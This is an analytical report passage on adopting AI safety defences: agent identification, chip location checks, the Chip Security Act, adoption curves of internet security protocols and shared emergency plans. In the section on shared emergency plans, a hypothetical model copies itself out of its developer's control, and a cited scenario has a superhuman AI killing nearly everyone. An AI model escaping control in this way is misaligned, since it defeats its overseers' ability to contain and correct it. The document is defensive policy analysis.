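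Some of the technology for identifying AI agents already exists. In 2025 Cloudflare began promoting a method in which an agent signs each request it sends to a website. The agent's operator publishes the matching public key, so the site can check that the request comes from that operator. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since July 2025.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents. The developers of seven publish stable details that let a website recognise the agent, while at least six agents imitate an ordinary browser. Developers publish no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30, and there is no information about outside testing for 23.

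An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found that developers provide plenty of information about what their agents can do but little about safety. Only 19.4% of the 67 systems in it had a published safety policy. The two editions chose their agents differently, so comparing them doesn't give a precise trend, but there is no sign that safety information has caught up with the spread of agents.

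Developers have a reason to hide their agents, because a website that recognises one can block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent was disguised as a person using Chrome. An agent that identifies itself may be less useful to its owner than a disguised one. Websites could reverse this incentive by giving identified agents better access.

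Identification is less useful against malicious agents, which won't volunteer an identity. A website can't reject every visitor without an agent identifier, because human visitors don't have one either. To exclude disguised agents, it would also need nearly all of its human visitors to adopt a way of proving they are human. Much less adoption is needed where customers already have to identify themselves. Banks and payment companies could refuse transactions from unidentified agents, and Visa launched a system for recognising shopping agents in October 2025. Such companies could spread identification quickly among agents that make purchases, but not among those that only read web pages or attack them.

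### Checking where a chip is

Training and running advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). The US restricts their export to China, but smugglers send them through other countries. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China this way in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Location checks are meant to reveal when a chip isn't where its buyer said it would be.

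One method limits how far a chip can be from a trusted server by timing its reply to a message. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a key stored inside it and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

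Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighbouring data centres. A well-resourced smuggler might also fake a chip's location, for example by extracting its key and using it on a computer in a permitted country.

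A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and the chips will still pass a location check. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules to limit such remote access. They require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

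### Checking what a chip is doing

More ambitious proposals would check what chips are used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes how countries could verify that nobody was breaking a limit on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the AI model held in its memory. Inspectors would collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the owner for a full account of the training that produced each one. They could then repeat small parts of the training to check whether the account was true.

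Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If a secret training run uses 1% of the chips and inspectors choose 300 at random, the chance that at least one comes from the secret run is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But this works only if the inspectors know about all the chips and the saved records are hard to fake. Smaller runs are also harder to detect, since inspectors would need a sample a hundred times larger to have the same chance of catching a run that used 0.01% of the chips. No government requires anything like this yet.

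### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification for exported AI chips (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). In early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it hadn't yet passed that year's.

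The Act would leave the method open. *The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper that supports the bill, says chipmakers could use software, hardware or on-site inspections. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) criticises the version that a House committee passed in March for allowing "periodic" inspections. If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move chips beforehand or bring them back.

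Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a basic security mechanism, and the March version gave it a year. The department would have two years from the law's passage to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. If the March deadlines survive and the bill becomes law in December 2026, the department could wait until December 2027 to require basic checks and until the end of 2030 to require stronger ones.

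In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who helped sponsor the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing to confirm this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It complains that the industry wants proof on a global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it.

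### Nvidia's own tool

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It was voluntary until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that rent out AI chips. The software estimates where the chips are from server data and the delay in the servers' communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin quotes a seller of Nvidia systems as saying that customers in Malaysia will gladly adopt the software if it helps them get approval to buy chips.

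Nvidia is a strong gatekeeper because these companies need its chips. But Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia hasn't announced a start date, which models the requirement covers, or what happens to a company that refuses. Nvidia also hasn't said how many of its chips are in use in total. In October 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put shipments of its Blackwell generation at six million GPUs, or about three million two-chip packages. The 100,000 that Fleet Intelligence covers would be about 3% of those packages, and a smaller share of all the chips Nvidia has sold.

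The tool reports where a chip is but doesn't stop it working. Foster plans a bill that would go further, requiring an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect. Nvidia is likely to resist. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). The concern is reasonable, since an attacker who gained control of a global licensing system could shut down chips everywhere.

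### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

If verification needs new hardware, it can spread only as fast as companies install new chips. IPv6 also had to wait for people to replace old equipment, but the number of AI chips is growing so fast that most of them are always recent.

Suppose total computing capacity grows by a factor g each year and nobody retires any chips. The capacity that existed T years ago is then g^(−T) of today's total. Everything else comes from chips sold since, so their share is

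1 − g^(−T)

With g = 2, the new chips make up 75% of the total after two years. In general, they reach a share s after T = −ln(1 − s) / ln g years.

| Annual growth factor g | New chips' share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 88% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 96% | 2.1 |

Epoch AI estimated g at about 2.3 for Nvidia's chips and later at about 3.3 with other makers included. If every new chip had a verification mechanism from December 2027, the mechanism would cover 90% of capacity by early 2030 with g = 3, or by spring 2031 with g = 2. Retiring old chips would bring these dates forward.

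Chip verification could spread sooner if chips already in use have suitable hardware. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says that attestation, the signed reporting that Fleet Intelligence relies on, works only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips. Blackwell chips began to arrive in large numbers around the start of 2025. If capacity doubles each year (g = 2), chips sold in the two years since then make up 75% of it. The share that supports attestation is lower, because Nvidia kept selling older models and other companies also make AI chips. But owners of chips that support it only need to install software, which a gatekeeper could make them do within months.

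### What the old chips can still do

Many unverified chips can remain in use even when the adoption share is high. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips when verification begins, all of them unverified. If capacity doubles each year and all new chips are verified, total capacity after two years will equal that of 80 million of the original chips, and 75% of it will be verified. The original 20 million chips will still be there, apart from those that have failed.

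The old chips will also become more useful as algorithms improve. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed for image classification about every nine months. If AI in general improves at that rate, a chip can do about six times as much after two years, so the 20 million old chips could do work that would have taken about 127 million at the start. Models trained on them would fall behind the newest ones but could still reach a fixed level of dangerous capability. Verification is therefore better suited to monitoring the most advanced training runs, which need huge numbers of new chips, than to stopping the spread of capabilities that already exist.

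The calculation also assumes that every new chip has the mechanism. If only a share c of new chips has it, verified chips make up c(1 − g^(−T)) of capacity. With c = 60% and g = 2, their share is 45% after two years and can never exceed 60%. The Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, not those that stay in the United States, where many of the largest data centres are. Chinese companies such as Huawei make their own AI chips, and American law can't require those chips to report anything to the US government.

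China objected in July when US lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Buyers who don't want American monitoring may also turn to Chinese chips as these improve. Covering nearly all the world's advanced chips would probably require an agreement between the United States and China, with a verification method that neither side could secretly control.

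## What made adoption fast or slow, and what that implies for AI safety plans

The proposals on labels, agents and chips would work only if AI companies, chip makers, website owners and governments all acted. Earlier defences give some idea of how long each group takes to act. The table shows years from when a workable specification or common set of checks existed.

| Defence, year specified, population | Years to half | Years to nine tenths | Needed coverage | Who can compel adoption | Ready before the threat? |
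|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP (1980), ARPANET hosts | 2.5 | just under 3 | nearly all | US Defense Department | no attacker involved |
| HTTPS (mid-1990s), page loads in Chrome | 21–22 | 24–25 | nearly all | browser makers | specified before, common only after |
| IPv6 (1998), Google's users | 27–28 | not reached | nearly all | nobody | specified before addresses ran out, hardly used by then |
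| DNSSEC signing (2005), domain names | not reached (7%) | not reached | both ends of each lookup | nobody | no |
| DNA screening (2009), makers of gene-length DNA | not reached (about 20%) | not reached | over 80%, by IFP's target | US research funders, since November 2026 | no known attack yet |
| RPKI signing (2012), IPv4 routes | 12 | not reached (67%) | each signed route helps | nobody | no |
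| RPKI filtering (2012), internet users | not reached (27%) | not reached | nearly all large carriers | nobody | no |
| Company identifiers (2012), privately negotiated derivatives by value | 7 or fewer | 7 or fewer | all large traders | financial regulators | no |
| Certificate Transparency (2013), Chrome's HTTPS connections | under 5 | 8 or fewer | every trusted certificate authority | Google | no |
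| Content labels (2022), AI-generated test posts | not reached (30%) | not reached | nine tenths of genuine pictures | EU and California, from 2026 | no |
| Post-quantum key exchange (2024), visitors' connections to Cloudflare | 1.2 | not reached (73%) | each connection helps | browser makers, large networks | before quantum computers, after attackers began recording |
| Urgent software fixes (new ones every day), flaws already under attack | 55 days | 6–12 months | nearly all | makers of self-updating products | rarely |

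The clinical trials register is missing because nobody has a complete list of trials to measure it against.

Five of the twelve defences reached nine tenths of their stated population. In four of those five, somebody could exclude or penalise anyone who hadn't adopted the defence. None of the four defences that nobody could be compelled to adopt has reached that level. Twelve cases can't prove much, and the choice of population makes some defences look more widely adopted than they are. For example, company identifiers cover nearly all of one market by value but only a few per cent of companies.

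### Fitting the curves

In Chrome, HTTPS rose from roughly 40% of page loads in 2015 to 95% in 2020. On the logistic curve with no plateau, the growth rate is

k = [ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.40/0.60)] / 5 ≈ 0.67 a year

At that rate, the climb from 10% to 90% takes 6.6 years. But Chrome's figure for 2020 ranged from 95% to 99%, depending on the operating system. Using 99% instead of 95% raises the estimated growth rate, k, by half to 1.0 and shortens the climb to 4.4 years. The change is this large because the estimate is very sensitive to small differences near the top of the curve.

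Post-quantum key exchange spread much faster, then slowed. Its share of visitors' traffic was under 3% at the start of 2024 (Cloudflare, *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security*, 2026) and passed half in the last week of October 2025 (Cloudflare, *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025*, 2025). That is a logistic growth rate of about 2 a year, which would have brought the share to 90% by December 2026. The actual share that month was 73% (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next*, 2026), so the growth rate since October 2025 has averaged only about 0.9 a year.

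The slowdown probably reflects how browser makers introduced the method. Chrome turned it on for desktop computers in March 2024 and for Android phones that November, when Firefox also turned it on for desktops. Apple began its rollout in autumn 2025. Each change added a large group of users. All the major browsers have now switched, so further growth depends mostly on people updating or replacing old devices. At 0.9 a year with no plateau, the share would reach 90% in spring 2028, but a plateau below 90% would fit the same data.

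| Defence and period | Growth rate k, a year | Years from 10% to 90% at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| IPv6, 2012–2018 | 0.6 | 7 |
| IPv6, 2018–2026 | 0.15 | 29 |
| RPKI signing, 2018–2024 | 0.4 | 11 |
| RPKI filtering, 2021–2026 | 0.24 | 18 |
| HTTPS in Chrome, 2015–2020 | 0.67–1.0 | 4.4–6.6 |
| Post-quantum key exchange, visitors, 2024 to October 2025 | 2 | 2.2 |
| The same, October 2025 to December 2026 | 0.9 | 5 |
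| Post-quantum key exchange, origin servers, 2023–2026 | 1.1 | 4 |

These rates were measured in different ways, but comparing technologies on one network reduces that problem. In Cloudflare's review of 2025, HTTPS carried over 95% of connections, post-quantum encryption covered 52% of human traffic, and IPv6 carried under a third of requests where both IPv4 and IPv6 were available (heise's *Cloudflare Report*). About three years after Cloudflare turned on post-quantum encryption, it had overtaken IPv6.

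### The wait before take-off

Growth rates leave out the time before rollout, which is the longest part of many transitions. Chrome first experimented with post-quantum encryption in July 2016, almost eight years before turning it on by default. A larger trial with Cloudflare in 2018 showed that the new keys made the first message of a connection too long for a single network packet. Some firewalls and other equipment could handle only one packet, so a small share of users lost their connections. Cloudflare thinks Chrome would have made the switch about five years earlier without this problem. In 2025, the quickest way of upgrading connections to origin servers would still have broken 0.05% of them, which Cloudflare considered too many to make it the default.

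Adoption of other defences was delayed for different reasons. HTTPS needed cheap certificates and pressure from browsers, RPKI needed large carriers to start filtering, and company identifiers needed regulators to require them. Extended backwards, the fitted HTTPS curve passes 10% in about 2012, some 17 years after Netscape introduced the protocol. Going from 10% to 90% then took less than half that time.

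Suppose an AI safety standard takes five years to reach take-off at 10% adoption, then climbs to 90% in 6.6 years, the pace of the lower estimate for HTTPS. It would reach 90% after 11.6 years. Eliminating the five-year wait would save more time than doubling the growth rate, which would save 3.3 years.

People can do much of this preparation before an emergency. Medical journals needed to give only a year's notice because the trials register was already running. Chrome's staff spent years persuading equipment makers to fix the faulty products. For AI, this would mean testing location checks on many kinds of chip, or finding out which websites break when an agent identifies itself, early enough to fix the faults.

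### Why some defences climbed faster

Post-quantum key exchange shows how much the number of decision-makers affects adoption, because different groups adopted the same method at different rates. In autumn 2025, it protected half of visitors' traffic to Cloudflare. A scan of the 100,000 most popular domains found that 39% supported it. Among the origin servers behind Cloudflare, only 3.7% did. A few browser makers had decided for the visitors, and large hosting companies had decided for many of the popular sites, but origin servers have many separate owners.

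GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains that Cloudflare measures visitors' connections and origin servers in different units, which may account for part of the gap between them. The post-quantum share of origin servers has since reached 12.8%, but Cloudflare's recent scans cover only servers that use TLS 1.3, which may raise the figure.

Adoption can be slow even when there are few decision-makers. The ARPANET had about 200 hosts, and they converted to TCP/IP within months of a deadline. About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, but perhaps a fifth of them had joined the industry's screening group after sixteen years. The ARPANET's managers could cut off a host that refused to convert. Nobody had similar power over the DNA companies, and screening brought them little benefit.

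Gatekeepers caused the steepest rises in adoption, for both the trials register and company identifiers. But people tend to do only what gatekeepers check before granting access, which is why some trial results are missing and some identifiers have lapsed. A rule requiring AI companies to file a safety plan before selling to the government would probably produce plans quickly, but the plans would be good only if someone reviewed them before allowing the sale.

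Lower costs helped mainly where people already had a reason to adopt a defence, as the owners of small websites did once browsers began warning users about HTTP. Some DNA companies still don't screen orders, even though free screening software is available.

Backward compatibility makes adoption easier, but it also allows the downgrade attacks that weaken signatures and secure routes. TCP/IP wasn't compatible with the old protocol, which is one reason it needed a deadline.

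Shocks have sped up adoption most in organisations that already had a solution almost ready. After Firesheep, Twitter switched to HTTPS years before most of the web. After Dan Kaminsky's discovery of a DNS flaw, operators installed a quick patch and left DNSSEC for later.

The most recent shock came on 2 December 2026, when US agencies warned about weaknesses in current cryptography. The next day, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. Cloudflare had been working on the migration for almost a decade, but many other companies are much less prepared. Kerner (2026), in *Post-quantum migration exposes what CIOs can’t see or change*, describes how hard it is to find vulnerable cryptography in old systems and in products that suppliers control.

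### A rival explanation from protocol designers

Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, give much less weight to gatekeepers. They compared eight groups of internet technologies, including some failures, and concluded that two factors matter most. A protocol has to meet a real need, ideally so that every organisation that must change something benefits overall. It must also benefit early adopters before everyone else joins. Free software and open specifications help too, especially when rival protocols are otherwise similar.

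Technical quality had little effect on early success. WEP, the first encryption for Wi-Fi, was badly designed but spread widely because any network could adopt it alone and there was no alternative. Inter-domain multicast, a way of sending one video stream to many viewers across the internet, failed. It needed support from every router on the path, and internet providers would have paid for much of the work while the makers of video applications got most of the benefit.

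This explains much of the table, including the slow spread of IPv6 and DNA screening, but it is less helpful on timing. Early adopters of HTTPS benefited from it, yet it took two decades to reach half of page loads. Thaler and Aboba could reply that most small sites gained less from HTTPS than a certificate cost. They also regard a "flag day", when everybody must switch at once, as the hardest way to introduce a protocol. The ARPANET's flag day was among the fastest transitions in the table, though they accept that it was manageable because the network was so small.

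The two explanations are compatible. Shared defences often bring little benefit to the organisation that pays for them, so by Thaler and Aboba's test they should spread slowly. A gatekeeper can change this by giving organisations a reason to adopt them. Certificate authorities had little reason of their own to publish their certificates, but they had to do so to keep Chrome's trust. Thaler and Aboba mention government incentives, but only as one of several ways to start adoption.

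Two of their other conclusions are worrying for AI. They advise waiting five to ten years before judging that a protocol has failed, but open AI models trail closed ones by only three to seven months. They also found that poor security rarely stops a protocol from spreading, because attackers take an interest only once it is popular. The Model Context Protocol for AI agents has followed the same pattern, with authentication lagging behind use.

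### Which AI safety plans could spread in time

AI safety plans differ most in who has to adopt them.

| Who must adopt | Examples | Closest past cases | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few AI developers or chip makers | Early access for defenders, watermarks in closed models, location checks on new chips | Post-quantum encryption in browsers, Certificate Transparency | Months to a few years once a gatekeeper acts |
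| Most organisations | Faster software fixes, post-quantum signatures, agent identifiers that websites check | RPKI filtering, IPv6, origin servers | 4 to nearly 30 years from 10% to 90%, possibly with a plateau |
| Rival states | Limits on large training runs, chip checks that cover China and the United States | Company identifiers | Over six years from G20 backing to Europe's broad rule, for a much less contentious measure |

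In the earlier example of the race condition, a defence had 2.75 years to go from 5% to 90% coverage, so it needed a growth rate of 1.9. Only the browser makers reached that rate, in 2024 and 2025. At the rate for origin servers, coverage would be about 52% at the deadline, and at the rate for RPKI filtering, 9%. A location check on chips could do better if every maker built it into all new chips immediately. If total capacity doubled each year, chips with the check would make up about 85% of it by the deadline, or about 70% if the makers took a year to start.

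A safety plan can sometimes be adopted faster if one company makes a decision that thousands would otherwise make separately. Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit's *Automatic Key Exchange* describes how Cloudflare now tests its customers' servers every day and chooses the best encryption each one supports. It tries the new setting on a small part of the traffic and reverses it if problems appear. About a third of the first million or so domains now prefer post-quantum encryption, without their owners doing anything. This can't help a server that lacks the necessary software, and 87% still do. Cloud companies could similarly install urgent fixes for hospitals, and payment companies could check AI agents for small shops.

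A treaty between rival states can't use this shortcut. The company identifier was also easier to agree on than such a treaty would be, because no government had to reveal military secrets or give up a lead over a rival. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha considers global coordination unrealistic under current conditions and suggests starting within countries, between allies or among AI companies, with procedures compatible enough to join up later.

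### Shared emergency plans

Mengesha applies this approach to how AI companies, cloud providers and governments should work together if prevention fails. AI companies' own safety policies mostly leave this open, though they cover when a company will add safeguards or hold back a model. Suppose a model copies itself out of its developer's control but can't yet improve itself. The developer might want cloud companies to find the copy and shut it down. Without an agreed plan, the companies could be discussing this for the first time during the emergency.

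The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies. AI companies, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would each file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. Reviewers would look for gaps and for plans that conflict. The basic version needs only some scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

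The registry needs few members to be useful, since even two companies would benefit from knowing each other's plans. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to invest together to prevent a catastrophe, and cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the danger point lay. Filed plans would remove some of the uncertainty about what others will do, though they wouldn't reveal the danger point. Containing an escaped model would require much wider membership, because the model could move to a cloud provider that hadn't joined.

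The trials register suggests that getting companies to file useful plans would be harder than getting them to file something. A company has reason to be vague because a precise trigger limits its freedom and may lose it business. Mengesha acknowledges that companies might also file detailed plans they can't or won't carry out. One proposed answer is a bond that a company loses if it fails to act when its trigger occurs. Such a bond resembles the journals' refusal to publish, except that somebody would have to decide during or after an emergency whether the trigger had been met.

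### Can past curves forecast AI defences?

The growth rates probably overstate how fast future defences will spread, because researchers collect long records mainly for technologies that succeed. For example, HTTPS has an adoption curve to fit, while public key pinning barely has one because hardly any sites adopted it. Nobody knows what share of proposed defences ever spread, so a rate of 0.67 describes how fast adoption may grow if a defence spreads at all. Including every abandoned proposal would make adoption look too slow, since some of those defences weren't needed.

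Past adoption may also have been slow because there was little urgency. Networks had a workaround that let them put off IPv6, and quantum computers seemed distant for years. A prepared company can move its deadline up by two years at short notice, as Cloudflare did, though it still has to meet the new one. But urgency has limits, since even the most urgent software fixes took 55 days to reach 50% adoption.

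AI could do much of the work of migration. *Post-quantum encryption upgrades could fall to cloud AI agents* (Anthony, 2026) quotes Jeff Wang, an executive at Cognition, who says these upgrades resemble the patching its agents already do. Cognition sells such agents, but there is other evidence. In *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, the AI company Mistral describes using AI agents to convert 40,000 lines of Fortran, an old programming language, for a European energy company. The program had no tests, so the team built a system to check that the old and new versions gave the same numbers, and people supervised the agents' work.

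Such checks can be automated. In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Lingamneni (2026) used agents to write tests for programs translated from COBOL to Java. The translations matched the originals in every accepted test. For the most realistic program, the tests covered 92% of the branches (the alternative paths the code can take). The programs were small, with at most 4,114 lines, and untested branches could still contain errors.

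AI tools speed up only part of a migration. In 2023 Cloudflare asked every engineering team to stop its other work, list the connections it was responsible for and upgrade them. Most upgrades were simple, but finding what needed upgrading took considerable time, which AI could probably shorten. AI can do less to shorten the wait for a supplier or for the audit of a certificate authority's new equipment. Suppose a migration takes 10 months for technical work and 14 for suppliers, audits and approvals. Doing the technical work ten times faster would cut the total from 24 months to 15, and no further speedup in coding could bring it below 14.

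In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin criticises a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. He objects that the scenario makes the leading AI vastly more powerful but leaves everyone else's defences almost unchanged. If the best AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-best AI should be able to install air filters and virus detectors in buildings. He thinks it would be very difficult to get everyone to use tools against AI manipulation in so little time, but that protecting the main decision-makers might be enough.

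This reply holds only if defenders have an AI nearly as good as the attacker's and are free to act on its advice. Using AI to find a flaw has so far been much easier than getting everyone to install the fix. Buterin's suggestion to protect decision-makers first is more promising, because fewer people must adopt the defences.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, because organisations adopt inventions much more slowly than researchers produce them. Criminals also need time to learn new tools and fit them into their work. But one capable group may be enough for an attack, even if most criminals haven't adopted AI. The rise in AI-assisted hacking in September 2026 came about three months after the release of GLM-5.2, then probably the best open model for cyber work.

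AI progress may also be speeding up. The UK AI Security Institute has shortened its estimates of the doubling time for AI cyber abilities, which suggests this is happening. If so, defenders will have less time to finish improving their tools.

### Buying time by delaying release

AI developers can give defenders more time by delaying a model's release, but the benefit depends on how far the defence has already spread. With k = 0.8, a defence at 5% coverage reaches only 7% during a six-month delay, while one at 50% reaches 60%. A delay does little for a defence that has barely begun to spread, unless people use the time to remove whatever is holding back its adoption.

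Restricting a model also has drawbacks. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing an AI system's knowledge of viruses might hinder a terrorist, but would also hinder students and scientists working on diseases. Restrictions on access may also be short-lived. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, generally prefer speeding up useful applications of AI to slowing down dangerous ones, because slowing a technology creates opponents, and if one developer holds back, another may take its place. Anyone can build a protective tool without asking permission. They admit that the lead gained by building a tool early may be short, because the market might soon have produced the same tool or a newer AI system might make it obsolete, but even a short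 lead can matter if it comes at a critical time. However, even if one group can build a tool alone, a shared defence still needs many others to adopt it.

Buterin, who also favours slowing the most advanced AI, warns that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead. Keeping a powerful model inside one company could therefore leave others less able to protect themselves. Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, reduces this problem. But open-source maintainers have so far fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.
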